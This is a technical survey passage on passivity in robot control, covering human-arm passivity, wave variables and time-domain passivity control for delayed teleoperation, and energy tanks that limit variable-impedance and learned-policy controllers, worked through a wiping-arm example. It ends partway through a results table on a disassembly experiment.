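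Suppose a person whose shortage of passivity is 27 N·s/m takes hold of the wiping arm, which has a stiffness of 1,000 N/m and a damping of 40 N·s/m. At 0.1 m/s the person supplies up to 0.27 W and the arm dissipates 0.4 W, so any oscillation dies out. With a damping of 20 N·s/m, the arm dissipates only 0.2 W. The net damping is then −7 N·s/m, and if the hand's own mass is ignored, an oscillation of the 3 kg arm roughly triples in size every second. However, the higher damping makes the arm trail its target by 1 cm instead of 5 mm at 0.25 m/s.

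This example is a worst case. The oscillation would run at about 3 Hz, faster than most deliberate movement, and a person's strength would soon limit it. Jazayeri and colleagues' subject was also following a screen, not reacting to the robot, so much of the energy he supplied could count as outside input instead. A steady push must count as outside input, because at 10 N and speed v it supplies 10v watts, which exceeds δv² for any fixed δ when v is low enough.

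Stiffening the arm does not by itself make it active. Atashzar and colleagues tested the arms of 11 healthy people and the wrists of 11, with some people in both groups. A robot moved the limb in eight directions with a mixture of ten sine waves of up to 2 Hz, while the person gripped the handle at under 5% or about 80% of full strength. They calculated the excess of passivity in each direction as the energy absorbed divided by the integral of v². On average, the firm grip raised this excess by 82% in the arm and 370% in the wrist. The excess also varied with direction, and in one participant's relaxed right arm it was three times as large in the highest direction as in the lowest.

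These people had no target to follow, so they had no reason to push back. That probably explains why a firm grip increased the margin here, while holding a position removed it in Dyck and colleagues' trials. Tense muscles absorb more energy, but a person who also moves the hand back into position can supply more energy than the muscles absorb.

### Surroundings with their own power

A conveyor belt keeps its speed whatever force the robot exerts, within the limits of its motor. Suppose the robot presses the cloth onto a belt moving at 0.2 m/s, with 10 N of friction. The arm's spring stretches 1 cm, then the cloth slides and friction turns the energy from the belt into heat. If the cloth snags, the arm moves with the belt. After half a second the spring has stretched 10 cm, pulls with 100 N and stores 5 J. No reasonable amount of damping prevents this, because the belt can supply whatever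 force is needed to overcome the damping.

A second robot under impedance control can supply energy for as long as its target keeps moving. Its designer can limit that energy or require the robot to be passive at the contact, but nobody can require a person to be passive.

A passive object such as a spring-loaded lid can speed up the arm by releasing stored energy, even though the stability guarantee still applies. If the lid holds 2 J and passes all of it to the 3 kg arm, the arm moves away at about 1.2 m/s. At its usual 0.25 m/s, the arm has less than a twentieth of that energy.

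Living tissue can also be active without any intention behind it, and Black and Salcudean give surgery inside a beating heart as an example.

Shao, Endo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interactive Force-Impedance Control* that a controller which feeds back the measured force with gain k_p adds k_p joules for every joule a person puts in along the controlled direction. They criticise an earlier design that monitored the controller's energy but assumed passive surroundings. Their own controller keeps a separate energy allowance of at most 0.1 J for such interactions and refills it at 0.03 W during interaction. If energy comes in faster than that, the allowance runs out and force control fades, then gradually returns after the interaction. A low refill rate makes the robot yield quickly in a collision, but it also makes the robot stop pressing when someone moves the workpiece on purpose.

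### Using limits on human dynamics

A designer who doesn't want to assume that a person is passive can measure the person's passivity. Atashzar and colleagues built a controller for rehabilitation robots that weakens the force on the patient when the patient's measured excess of passivity is small and passes it on in full when the excess is large. The allowed force is proportional to the excess. The measurements came from a separate session, but Oliver, Paik and colleagues note in *The MyoPassivity Puzzle* that a real-time controller needs the excess at each instant.

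Buerger starts from the objection that passivity is too strict for robots that touch human limbs and also, in principle, not strict enough. It is too strict because, as Fasse and Hogan argued, every human limb has some mass and limited stiffness. It is not strict enough in principle because the nervous system has feedback loops with long delays, so a limb may not be passive at all.

He illustrates the first point with a screw-driven therapy robot, which had too much friction and inertia to feel light. Force feedback with a gain of 5 cut both by a factor of six. In a model of a robot with some flexibility in its structure, any gain above 1 makes the robot non-passive, so a passive controller can't reduce the robot's apparent inertia by more than half. The therapy robot was unstable against stiff springs, but it was stable in extensive tests with human arms, and therapists used it in clinical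 trials.

Buerger's alternative, complementary stability, requires a robot to be stable with every environment it is expected to meet and no others. Describe the robot by its impedance Z, force per unit of velocity, and the limb by its admittance Y, velocity per unit of force. Both vary with frequency. Write Y = Y_n + Δ, where Y_n is a typical limb and Δ is the deviation due to posture, muscle tension and differences between people. The characteristic equation of the coupled system contains

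1 + ZY = (1 + ZY_n)(1 + ZΔ/(1 + ZY_n))

If the robot is stable with the typical limb, and Δ is itself stable, it remains stable with all the others as long as

|Δ| < |1 + ZY_n| / |Z|

at every frequency. This is the small gain theorem, which says that a feedback loop is stable if a signal shrinks each time it goes round. Suppose that at some frequency the robot acts as a negative damper with Z = −20 N·s/m, while a typical hand absorbs energy like a damper of 50 N·s/m, so that Y_n = 0.02. The limit on Δ is then 0.6/20 = 0.03. A looser hand with Y = 0.05, equivalent to a damper of 20 N·s/m, is exactly at the limit, because it absorbs only as much as the robot supplies.

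The method also allows for active limbs if the data include them. A computer searches many controllers, discards those that fail the test and picks the one that best hides the robot's friction and inertia. In *Complementary Stability and Loop Shaping for Improved Human–Robot Interaction*, Buerger and Hogan (2007) tried such a controller on a real robot. It was stable and outperformed a state-of-the-art controller.

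This works for a therapy robot because designers know it will be attached to a person. A wiping arm also touches the table, which acts as the kind of stiff spring that destabilised Buerger's robot. Its designer has to add the table to the list of expected environments, along with heavy objects and a hand supported by the table. As the list grows to cover nearly all springs and masses, the requirement approaches passivity again, and most of the performance gain disappears.

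### What a designer can assume

A hand resting on the table is reasonably close to passive, especially before the person has had time to react. The designer should still give the robot arm more damping than passivity requires, since the results for relaxed people depend partly on how researchers treat measurement error. Most of the detailed evidence also comes from healthy adults in their twenties and thirties. Atashzar and colleagues say that the passivity of stroke patients' arms still needs a clinical study.

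If people may push the arm aside, the designer can treat the push as an outside force of limited size. The arm's motion then stays bounded, although it may still be fast enough to hurt someone else. People who hold the arm in place or fight it are harder to account for, because they can have a shortage of passivity. The figure of 27 N·s/m comes from one man, so it gives a rough scale but can't be used to set a design limit. For that, the designer needs tests in which a range of people actively resist the robot.

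A wiping arm should not depend on a person's excess passivity to stay stable, because the next thing it touches may be a bare table. Powered machinery, such as a moving belt, needs its own model that includes the belt's speed and the maximum force its motor can exert.

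## Wave variables and time-domain passivity control under delay

In bilateral teleoperation, a person moves a handle, a remote arm copies the motion, and motors in the handle reproduce the force that the arm meets. If messages between the handle and the arm arrive late, the link between them can supply more energy than it has received. The link may therefore not be passive, even when the person, the arm and the table it touches all are.

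Delays vary widely between teleoperation systems. *Telerobotics* (Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues, 2016) describes a 1993 experiment in which people on the ground controlled a robot aboard a Space Shuttle. The round-trip delay of six to seven seconds ruled out force feedback. A later arm outside the International Space Station had a direct radio link with a delay of about 20 ms, and its operators could feel what it touched.

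### How a late message creates energy

Suppose an operator controls the wiping arm from another building, and every message takes 0.1 s to arrive. The handle's velocity moves the target of the arm's 1,000 N/m spring, and the spring's force goes back to the handle. The cloth starts at the table surface with the spring relaxed. The operator pushes the handle down at 0.1 m/s for 0.2 s, then holds it still.

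The target starts to move at 0.1 s and stops at 0.3 s, 2 cm below the surface. The cloth now presses with 20 N and the spring holds 0.2 J. But no force reaches the handle until 0.2 s, when the operator stops pushing. The operator has met no resistance and done no work, so the link must have created the 0.2 J.

The return trip also creates energy. When the operator lets the handle rise at the same speed, it pushes upward with the full 20 N throughout the 0.2 s, because the signal that the spring is relaxing has not yet arrived. The operator receives 0.4 J, but the arm's spring releases only the 0.2 J it stored. The round trip adds 0.4 J in total.

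When a person is holding the handle, this energy can feed an oscillation. Slotine and Niemeyer's patent *Telerobotic system* describes the sequence for delays longer than a person's reaction time, roughly 0.1 s. The operator keeps pushing while waiting to feel contact, so the remote arm is already pressing hard when the contact force reaches the handle. The force throws the handle backwards, the arm copies that motion and overshoots, and the swings grow.

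Enough damping can absorb the extra energy. For a link in which the handle and the arm each follow the other through a spring of stiffness K, Niemeyer and colleagues give the condition

B_d > K(T₁ + T₂)/2

where B_d is the damping at each end and T₁ and T₂ are the delays in the two directions. With 1,000 N/m and 0.1 s each way, that is 100 N·s/m, so the operator feels 25 N of drag when moving at 0.25 m/s through empty air. The designer also has to choose the damping for the worst delay, and the drag remains when the network is fast.

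### Sending waves

A long electrical cable delays a signal too, yet it never creates energy. Anderson and Spong (1989), in *Bilateral control of teleoperators with time delay*, used scattering theory, which describes how waves pass through and bounce off the parts of a system, to make a communication link behave in the same way. Their control law is stable for any passive environment and any constant delay, and they tried it on a hand controller with one axis of motion. Niemeyer and Slotine (1991), in *Stable adaptive teleoperation*, expressed the idea in what they called wave variables:

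u = (bv + F)/√(2b),  w = (bv − F)/√(2b)

The handle's end of the link sends u to the arm, and the arm's end sends w back. The constant b, the wave impedance, has the units of damping, and the designer chooses it. Squaring and subtracting gives

½(u² − w²) = [(bv + F)² − (bv − F)²]/(4b) = vF

The power through the port is therefore the power of the outgoing wave minus that of the returning one. Neither can be negative.

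Use the subscript m for the handle's end and s for the arm's end. With a constant delay T, u_s(t) = u_m(t − T) and w_m(t) = w_s(t − T). The energy that has entered the link, less the energy that has left it, is

∫₀ᵗ (v_mF_m − v_sF_s) dτ = ½∫₀ᵗ (u_m² − w_m² − u_s² + w_s²) dτ = ½∫ₜ₋ᴛᵗ (u_m² + w_s²) dτ ≥ 0

Everything sent before t − T has arrived and cancels out. Only the energy of the waves still in transit remains, so the link stores energy but cannot generate it, whatever the size of T.

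Suppose the earlier example uses wave variables with b = 50 N·s/m. Until a wave comes back, w is zero at the handle, so F = bv and the operator feels a plain damper. Pushing at 0.1 m/s takes 5 N, and over 2 cm the operator does 0.1 J of work. At the arm, the incoming wave sets 50v_s + F_s = 10 N, so the spring force rises towards 10 N. By 0.3 s it has reached 9.8 N, and the spring has stored 0.048 J of the operator's work while the other 0.052 J is still in the link.

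Wave variables also limit the initial force on a hand under the cloth. Over the plain link, the force grows while the operator pushes without feeling anything, so a delay of 1 s each way would allow 200 N. With waves, the force can't exceed 2bv, or 10 N here, before the first reply arrives, however long that takes. It can rise later if the operator keeps pushing.

The drawback is that contact feels softer. Once the motion settles, the two ends differ in position by FT/b, as if the link were a spring of stiffness b/T. Here that stiffness is 500 N/m, which in series with the arm's own spring makes 333 N/m. An operator who holds the handle 2 cm down therefore presses on the table with 6.7 N instead of 20 N. At a delay of 1 s, the link's stiffness is only 50 N/m, and a tabletop feels very soft.

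Raising b stiffens the link but makes the handle feel heavy. Niemeyer and colleagues say that an operator would ideally keep b low in free motion and raise it just before contact.

### Echoes, drift and changing delay

A wave that reaches the end of the link partly reflects unless the system there behaves like a damper with coefficient exactly b. Slotine and Niemeyer warn that the operator must then work out whether an incoming force carries new information from the remote arm or is an echo of the operator's own movement. Repeated echoes also make the system oscillate. They add controllers to match the impedance at each end, although they could not match it perfectly on a force-controlled handle.

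Position can also drift, because the waves carry velocity and force but not position. Chopra, Spong and colleagues point out in *On Position Tracking in Bilateral Teleoperation* that passive schemes do not generally make the positions agree, and that contact or an initial mismatch can separate them. For the wiping arm, an unnoticed height error of 1 cm changes the pressing force by 10 N.

In *Control of Robotic Manipulators under Input/Output Communication Delays*, Liu and Chopra (2011) studied the same problem without an operator, using a network to connect a robot to its position controller. Even small constant delays could destabilise this system, but wave variables made it stable for any constant delay. However, their proof shows that the robot reaches the commanded angle only if the controller's initial estimate of the robot's position is correct. If that estimate is off by one degree,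 the robot settles one degree away from its goal. They later added delayed position feedback, which guarantees that the robot reaches its goal even when the delay varies.

Varying delay also breaks the energy proof. Suppose the delay grows by 0.2 s every second. A wave that took 1 s to send then takes 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 s to play out at the other end. Its height is unchanged, so it delivers 25% more energy than the sender put in. Lozano, Chopra and Spong, in *Passivation of Force Reflecting Bilateral Teleoperators with Time Varying Delay*, show that a shrinking delay does no such harm, and that multiplying each arriving wave by a gain f restores passivity if

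f² ≤ 1 − dT/dt

In the example, f can be at most about 0.89. In their simulation with a steadily growing delay, the remote arm's speed grew without limit even in free air until the gain was added, which kept it bounded. A fixed gain has to be set for the fastest growth in delay that might occur on the network, so it weakens every signal the rest of the time too.

Engineers still use wave variables. For example, *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) uses them to send pedal and steering signals. But *Beyond Wave Variables* (2025) argues that noise and fluctuating delay often degrade the method and sometimes make it unstable, and proposes a data-driven replacement.

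### Counting energy as it flows

Wave variables shape every signal, including those that would have caused no trouble. Hannaford and Ryu (2002), in *Time-domain passivity control of haptic interfaces*, proposed to measure the energy instead and step in only when the sum shows a deficit. Their method has a passivity observer, which keeps the sum, and a passivity controller, which adds damping. At each step of length Δt, the software does the following:

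1. Read the handle's velocity v and calculate the force F that the link or simulation wants to apply against it.
2. Add F·v·Δt to the running sum W, along with whatever energy the added damping removed in the previous step.
3. If W is zero or more, apply F unchanged.
4. If W is negative, set α = −W/(v²Δt) and apply F + αv.

Positive F·v means that the operator is putting energy in. Take Δt = 1 ms and a handle that moves down into contact and then rebounds:

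| Step | v (m/s) | F wanted (N) | Energy in this step (mJ) | Sum W (mJ) | Damping α (N·s/m) | Force applied (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 20 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | −0.10 | 25 | −2.5 | −0.5 | 50 | 20 |
| 4 | −0.10 | 15 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 150 | 0 |

In step 3, the handle would have given back 2.5 mJ when only 2 mJ was available, so the damping takes 5 N off the push, which brings the sum back to zero. In step 4, no energy is left, so the damping cancels the push completely.

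*Testing Time Domain Passivity Control of Haptic Enabled Systems* (Hannaford, Ryu and colleagues, 2002) describes experiments at three laboratories, without communication delay. In one test, an operator moved a handle at about 0.2 m/s into a simulated wall with a stiffness of 90,000 N/m. The contact oscillated unstably without the controller, but with it the handle settled after about 13 bounces. In another test, a remote arm struck a steel wall. Without the controller, contact was stable at 23 mm/s but unstable at 120 mm/s. With the controller, the arm came to rest after about seven bounces at the higher speed.

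In the test with 13 bounces, the early bounces absorbed energy, which the observer recorded as credit, so the controller did nothing until later bounces had used it up. Hannaford and colleagues therefore reset the sum to zero whenever the force stayed below 0.2 N for 10 ms, which they took as a sign of free motion. The handle then settled in about eight bounces. The rule needs tuning, though, and would never reset the sum while a wiping cloth stayed on the table. If the observer measured energy only at the handle, a minute of wiping at 1 W would build up 60 J of credit, and the controller would not act until the system had generated that much energy.

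Low speed causes a different problem because the correcting force, αv = −W/(vΔt), grows as speed falls. A deficit of 0.5 mJ requires 5 N at 0.1 m/s but 50 N at 0.01 m/s. Measured speed is also coarse when the handle moves slowly. The first handle registered position in steps of 0.008 mm, so at 1,000 Hz a single step appears as a jump of 8 mm/s. When Hannaford and colleagues had the remote arm slide along a slanted steel wall, a motion close to wiping, the controller kept contact stable but its output looked like noise. A designer can cap the damping, but this leaves part of the deficit for later steps.

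Tests suggest that some energy also gets past the controller. *Passive Variable Impedance For Shared Control* (2026) compared time-domain passivity control with its own method, which limits the stretch of the spring. In an impact test, time-domain control let out 1.01 J more than passivity allows, enough to set a free 3 kg arm moving at about 0.8 m/s. An energy tank exceeded the limit by 1.17 J. These results come from robots whose stiffness changes during the task, and from the developers of a rival method.

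### The same sum across a delayed link

The observer needs the energy at both ends of the link, but neither end has current information about the other. Each end therefore keeps a running total of the energy that has entered there and sends it to the other end, which lets out no more than the latest total it has received. This total never falls, so an old value is a safe underestimate. *Multi-DoF Time Domain Passivity Approach Based Drift Compensation for Telemanipulation* (2019) models the link in a way that covers constant delay, varying delay and lost messages.

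The controller corrects the force at the handle and the velocity command at the remote arm. *Whole-Body Bilateral Teleoperation of a Redundant Aerial Manipulator* (2020) applies this method to a flying robot with an arm. Correcting the velocity command makes the arm's position drift from the handle's. If the controller cuts a command of 0.10 m/s to 0.06 m/s for a quarter of a second, the arm falls 1 cm behind the handle, and the velocity signal contains nothing that would correct the error.

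Several methods correct position drift by adding a small velocity when the energy sum allows it. *Smoother Position-Drift Compensation for Time Domain Passivity Approach based Teleoperation* (2020) notes that two earlier methods cause force spikes if a lot of drift has built up before the correction starts, and it aims to avoid them. These spikes are a particular concern when someone's hand is on the table, because the energy rule does not prevent them.

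### One layer for the task, another for energy

Niemeyer and colleagues call the observer and controller corrective because they act after detecting a violation. A preventive method checks each command against the available energy before sending it to the motors. *Bridging the gap between passivity and transparency* (Franken, Stramigioli and colleagues, 2010) describes a preventive system with two layers. The upper layer, called the transparency layer, computes the torque that would best make the arm follow the operator and the operator feel the table. It may use any method, including a simulated copy of the remote surface that responds to the operator without delay. The lower layer, called the passivity layer, sets how much of that torque the motors may apply.

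Each side keeps an energy tank, a number recording how much energy its motors may still use. The software calculates the energy used in each step from the motor torque and the change in joint angle. To supply the remote arm, the handle's side subtracts energy from its tank and sends that amount in a message, which the arm's side adds to its own tank on arrival. These transfers never raise the total, since energy in a late message just arrives late and energy in a lost message is lost. Torque and motion data travel separately. When the handle's tank runs low, a little extra damping on the handle refills it with energy from the operator's movement.

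The passivity layer can limit the torque τ in three ways. It sets it to zero when the tank is empty. It can also require

T_s·τ·ω_max ≤ H

where T_s is the time to the next update, ω_max is the highest joint speed expected and H is the energy in the tank, so that even the worst case cannot overspend. The last option is a cap that shrinks with the tank. Franken and colleagues used the force of a spring holding the same energy, √(2kH). For the wiping arm, with k = 1,000 N/m and 0.05 J left, that would be 10 N.

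In the simulation, messages took 1 s to arrive, and the remote arm was pressing against a wall when the link failed. Its tank kept sending energy out but received none, so the cap fell and the arm eased off until it applied no force. It resumed smoothly when the link returned 18 s later. A rule based only on energy would not have made the arm release the wall, because an arm pressing on a still object spends no energy. One drawback was that a large share of the energy the operator had supplied was in transit.

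In *Bilateral telemanipulation With time delays*, Franken, Stramigioli and colleagues (2011) followed with experiments on real devices and didn't need to assume anything about the delay. In *Two-Layer-Based Multiarms Bilateral Teleoperation Architecture*, Minelli, Piccinelli and colleagues (2023) extended the design to several arms that share one energy tank.

### Demonstrations and learned policies

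Force feedback now matters to robot learning because many policies learn contact tasks from teleoperated demonstrations. *Input-gated Bilateral Teleoperation* (2025) argues that operators who can't feel contact through the handle struggle to apply consistent forces, which degrades the recorded data. *Compliance for Free* sends position and force both ways during recording, then uses the arm's own torque sensors to work out the stiffness its policy should learn.

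If a passivity controller stabilises such a link by altering the remote arm's command, the recorded data contain motions that the operator did not make. *LocoPilot* (2026), a system for recording demonstrations on robots that move around while handling objects, therefore limits energy only at the handle. It leaves the robot's command exactly as it will be when a policy takes over. It scales back the reflected force whenever that force would inject more energy than a small tank holds, so the operator sometimes feels less force than the robot meets. Damping in the handle fills the tank up to a maximum, so the energy available for injection cannot grow without limit, as it could with the early passivity observers.

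*Trading Transparency for Stability* (2026) makes a similar choice for opening the doors of furniture that could tip over. It puts an observer and controller on the operator's side and proves that the system stays passive, but its experiments used a local connection and so did not test the proof under delay. *Bilateral Teleoperation with Compliant 6-DOF Pose-and-Force Sensing* (2026) emulated poor networks. An operator pressed a remote tool on a rigid plate with about 3 N, dragged it sideways and lifted it off. Contact sometimes oscillated, but the oscillations did not grow, and the operator's side always put in more energy than the plate's side took out. This is encouraging for remote wiping, although three repetitions of one gentle motion can't establish passivity in general.

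Delay remains when a learned policy replaces the operator. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) gives 50 to 300 ms for one pass through a vision-language-action model. *Speculative Policy Orchestration* (2026) considers network delays of 30 to 100 ms for policies that run in the cloud. It relies on prediction instead of passivity, computing actions ahead of time and checking them on the robot.

The two-layer design has carried over more directly. The policy replaces the transparency layer, and a passivity layer next to the motors limits what the policy can do. Zanella and colleagues used an energy tank this way in simulation, and *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks* (2025) applies tank limits while the policy learns and when it runs. *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness* (2025) multiplies each command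 by a factor between 0 and 1 so the next step cannot use more energy than the tank holds. This rule is nearly the same as T_s·τ·ω_max ≤ H, but it uses the current power instead of the worst case.

In teleoperation, the operator's muscles supply the energy for the remote arm's work. This part of the design does not transfer to a policy, which has no handle from which the controller could collect energy before the target moves. *Demonstration Calibrated Port-Hamiltonian Retuning for Manipulation Policies* (2026) instead takes an energy budget from recorded demonstrations, checks the policy's predictions against it and scales the controller's gains accordingly before the robot starts work.

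## Energy tanks

A policy can add energy to an arm without moving its target, because stiffening a stretched spring also does work. A spring of stiffness K stretched by x stores ½Kx², so raising the stiffness by ΔK adds ½ΔK·x². Suppose someone has pushed the wiping arm 5 cm off its target, and the policy then raises the stiffness from 200 to 1,000 N/m. This adds 1 J to the spring, enough to accelerate the 3 kg arm from rest to 0.8 m/s when the person lets go.

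Softening the spring removes energy only if the spring is stretched at the time. A policy that stiffens the spring at full stretch and softens it as the arm passes its target therefore adds another joule with every push.

In the passivity proof for a fixed target, this energy appears as an extra term. Writing x̃ for x − x_d and leaving out joint friction, the stored energy now changes at the rate

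dV/dt = vᵀF_ext − vᵀDv + ½x̃ᵀK̇x̃

where K̇ is the rate of change of the stiffness. Michel, Ott and Lee (2020), in *Passivity-based variable impedance control for redundant manipulators*, point out that the last term can have either sign, so the controller may supply energy while the stiffness is rising.

One remedy is to limit how fast the stiffness may rise, and Kronander and Billard published conditions for this in 2016. For a mass m with constant damping D, they reduce to K̇ < 2(D/m)K. With a damping of 40 N·s/m, the wiping arm's stiffness may rise at a rate of up to 27 times its current value per second, so going from 200 to 1,000 N/m must take more than 60 ms. The condition doesn't depend on the arm's position, so an engineer can check a planned stiffness profile before the robot moves.

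However, the condition guarantees only that an undisturbed arm settles at its target, not that the arm is passive at the contact. A person who pushes the arm 5 cm against the soft spring does 0.25 J of work. If the spring then stiffens over a tenth of a second, which the condition allows, the arm can return up to 1.25 J.

### Building the tank

An energy tank lets the controller apply a force that might break passivity, as long as the energy comes from a fixed supply. Califano and colleagues trace the idea to 2004 work on routing energy between systems and to a 2006 paper on teleoperation by Secchi, Stramigioli and Fantuzzi.

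The tank has a single state s, a number in the controller's memory, and its energy is

E_t = ½s²

Let w be the force that the controller wants to apply. When the end effector moves at velocity v, this force delivers the power wᵀv to the arm. The controller applies w and at the same time updates the tank by

ds/dt = −wᵀv/s

Since dE_t/dt = s·ds/dt, the tank's energy changes at the rate −wᵀv, so the tank loses exactly the energy the arm gains. If someone pushes the arm against the force w, wᵀv is negative and the tank fills.

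The proof of passivity takes two lines. Let V be the energy of the arm and of the passive part of its controller. Then

dV/dt ≤ vᵀF_ext + wᵀv

d(V + E_t)/dt ≤ vᵀF_ext

The arm and tank together are therefore passive at the point of contact, with storage function V + E_t. The proof holds for any w, including one produced by a learned policy or a random number generator.

The update divides by s, so s must not be zero. The controller therefore stops applying w when the tank's energy E_t is below a minimum level ε, unless the force would refill the tank. It multiplies w by a factor α, which is 0 if E_t < ε and wᵀv ≥ 0, and 1 otherwise.

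For variable stiffness, Michel and colleagues split the spring into two parts. One has constant stiffness and is passive by itself, while the force of the variable part goes through the tank. In the wiping example, the constant part could be 200 N/m and the variable part up to 800 N/m. At a stretch of 5 cm, the variable part pulls with up to 40 N.

When the arm is at rest, stiffening the spring draws no energy from the tank at first, because v is zero and no power flows. *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks* shows this effect in its training runs. The controller withdraws the energy as the arm moves back toward the target, and the whole return takes 1 J. If the tank holds only 0.6 J above its minimum, the variable force cuts out 3.2 cm from the target, and the constant spring pulls the arm the rest of the way.

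Michel and colleagues simulated a four-joint arm with varying stiffness and 35 J in the tank. When the stiffness varied regardless of the tank, the total energy sometimes rose even though nobody was pushing the arm. When the tank limited the changes in stiffness, the total energy only fell, but the stiffness stopped following its planned course once the tank ran out. They concede that the tank made no major difference to how well the arm performed its task, so the main reason to use it is that it guarantees passivity.

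### The exponential tank

A 2018 proposal tried to avoid the awkward shut-off rule by defining the tank's energy as eˢ instead of ½s². An exponential is always positive, so the update should never divide by zero.

Califano and colleagues refute this with the example of a constant force accelerating a mass from rest. If a force of 10 N pushes the 3 kg arm without friction and the tank starts with 1 J, the arm moves 10 cm in 0.245 s. The force has then done 1 J of work, so the tank is empty whatever formula describes it. With the exponential, s reaches minus infinity at that moment, and the equations have no solution after it.

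The energy in the tank depends only on the work done on the arm, and the choice of formula changes only the scale on which the controller reads it. Califano and colleagues call the supposed advantage a "coordinate-based illusion". The exponential also has no minimum at any finite s, so the total energy can no longer be used to prove that the arm and tank are stable at rest. They conclude that using the quadratic form loses no generality and that the controller has to check for an empty tank in any case.

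### Refilling, capping and closing the tank

A tank that only empties will eventually stop the variable part of the task. Ferraguti, Secchi and Fantuzzi, who applied tanks to variable stiffness in 2013, refilled theirs with energy that the controller's damping had removed from the arm. With a refill fraction β between 0 and 1, the tank's energy changes at the rate

dE_t/dt = βvᵀDv − wᵀv

The total V + E_t then loses (1 − β)vᵀDv to damping instead of vᵀDv, which is still a loss, so the proof holds. In Michel and colleagues' simulation, a refill fraction of 0.8 helped the arm follow its planned stiffness more closely, and the total energy still decreased throughout.

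When the target moves, refilling can credit the tank with energy that no outside source supplied. With a damping of 40 N·s/m, the wiping arm dissipates 2.5 W as it travels through free air at 0.25 m/s. A refill fraction of 0.8 returns 2 W to the tank, or 120 J a minute. All of this energy comes from the motors, because the moving target keeps stretching the spring. To prevent the false credit, the controller must also deduct 2.5 W from the tank for moving the target.

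Abdelwadoud (2024), who appears as Michel on the 2020 paper, notes in the thesis *Variable Impedance Control for Compliant Robot Interactions* that its passivity analysis holds only for fixed targets. Wiping moves the target, so anyone who uses such a tank for this has to make it account for the energy involved in that motion.

Even with correct accounting, a person who pushes the arm around for a while can fill the tank. Designers therefore cap it, and the controller discards any energy above the cap. Michel and colleagues cite a 2010 warning that without a cap, stored energy could mask behaviour that is unstable in practice. A robot guide dog in *Understanding User Preferences of a Slope-Aware Variable-Admittance Filter* (2026) stores dissipated energy, uses it when the stiffness rises, and keeps the tank's energy between an upper and a lower limit.

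An abrupt shut-off causes trouble of its own. In the example with 0.6 J, the pull on the arm drops by 25 N in a single step, and if the tank hovers around its minimum, the force can switch on and off rapidly. Tveter, Sæbø and colleagues (2025), in *Passive Multi-Task Compliance Control with Strict Priority through Energy Tanks*, fade the force out over a band of width δ above the minimum:

α = ½[1 − cos(π(E_t − ε)/δ)]

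They used a band of 0.003 J in simulation but widened it to 0.05 J on a real arm to prevent sudden accelerations. A wider band weakens the force more gradually, but the weakening starts while the tank still has usable energy. *A Novel Safety-Aware Energy Tank Formulation Based on Control Barrier Functions* (Michel, Saveriano and Lee, 2024) instead uses a barrier function to get smooth commands.

### Motion of the spare joints

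Tanks can also cover energy unrelated to stiffness. A seven-joint arm can use its spare joint for a second task, such as keeping its elbow away from the person at the table. Many controllers keep this task from disturbing the cloth by passing its torques through a null-space projection, which removes any part that would affect the main task.

The projection changes the torque but not the velocity that the controller uses to compute its spring and damper forces. The power reaching the joints can therefore exceed the power leaving the controller, and the arm is then no longer passive. A tank can supply the difference until it is empty.

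Earlier designs then applied the same projection to the velocity. This restores passivity, but the controller no longer has an accurate position for the elbow, and the second task can end with a lasting error. Tveter and colleagues drop the projection instead, so all tasks have equal priority while the tank is empty.

On a real seven-joint arm with 0.8 J of energy available, the older method left an average error of more than 4.5° in the tool's orientation, a lower-priority task, while the new method left almost none. In simulation, however, the new method's performance on the main task dropped for a while after the tank ran out of energy.

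Tveter and colleagues recommend the older method when the main task is safety-critical. The wiping arm meets that condition if its main task is to control how the cloth presses on a surface where a hand may be resting, since a small error in the elbow's position is usually less serious than an error in how the cloth presses.

### What a full tank permits

Designers typically start the tank with its minimum level plus the task energy. The task energy is the least the tank must supply for the arm to finish its task, which is 60 J for a minute of wiping without refills. If all 60 J went into the arm's motion at once, the 3 kg mass would reach 6.3 m/s. The passivity proof covers both the slow wipe and the sudden lunge, because the total V + E_t doesn't rise in either case.

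Califano and colleagues warn that nothing in the basic tank prevents a rapid release of energy, and that a large initial budget and refilling both make this risk worse. Abdelwadoud notes that designers often do not relate the tank to a clear measure of safety, and considers this a major shortcoming of the literature.

The simplest response is a smaller budget. For an arm that starts at rest and moves freely, without refills, Abdelwadoud sets the initial energy to

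E_0 = E_max − ½x̃₀ᵀK_c x̃₀

where E_max is the highest kinetic energy allowed, K_c is the constant part of the stiffness and x̃₀ is the initial distance from the target. If the limit is 1 J and the constant 200 N/m spring starts with a stretch of 5 cm, that spring can contribute 0.25 J, so the tank may start with 0.75 J. Zanella and colleagues add that a designer can't simply start the tank at the safe limit if dissipated energy refills it, because the refills raise the amount that the controller can deliver. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) builds its tank around an ISO energy limit, and a designer can also take a budget from trial runs of a learned policy.

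A small tank can be needlessly restrictive. In a simulation by Abdelwadoud, a 1 kg mass on a gradually stiffening spring had to stay below 1 J of kinetic energy. With a 1 J tank, the mass never exceeded 0.6 J and stopped short of its target when the tank ran out. The alternative used a tank with an arbitrary starting level and a controller that predicted the kinetic energy one step ahead and reduced the tank's output only when the prediction exceeded 1 J. The mass then reached its target within the limit, although the spring's stiffness temporarily lagged behind the plan. On a real arm, this prediction depends on good estimates of the arm's mass matrix and outside forces.

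### Limiting the rate

Another response is to limit power, so that even a full tank can empty only slowly. *Valve-based Virtual Energy Tanks* (Shahriari, Johannsmeier and Haddadin, 2018) introduced tanks with valves that can meet power goals as well as ensure passivity, and can favour the more important of several tasks. Shao and colleagues' force controller keeps its separate allowance for human contact in one chamber of such a tank.

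A basic power limit multiplies the force by

γ = P_max/(wᵀv)

whenever wᵀv exceeds P_max, and leaves the force unchanged otherwise.

Hjorth, Lamon and colleagues (2023), in *Design of an Energy-Aware Cartesian Impedance Controller for Collaborative Disassembly*, tested this idea with a real robot arm that pressed a drill onto a screw. The screw was 10 mm shorter than the length programmed into the arm, so the drill bit lost contact partway through the unscrewing and the arm dropped towards the workbench. The tank started with 3 J and could release energy at no more than 0.175 W. After the unscrewing, a person pushed the arm away and let go.

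| Controller | Impact after the screw came loose (N) | Impact after a person let go (N) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary impedance control | 15 | 18 |
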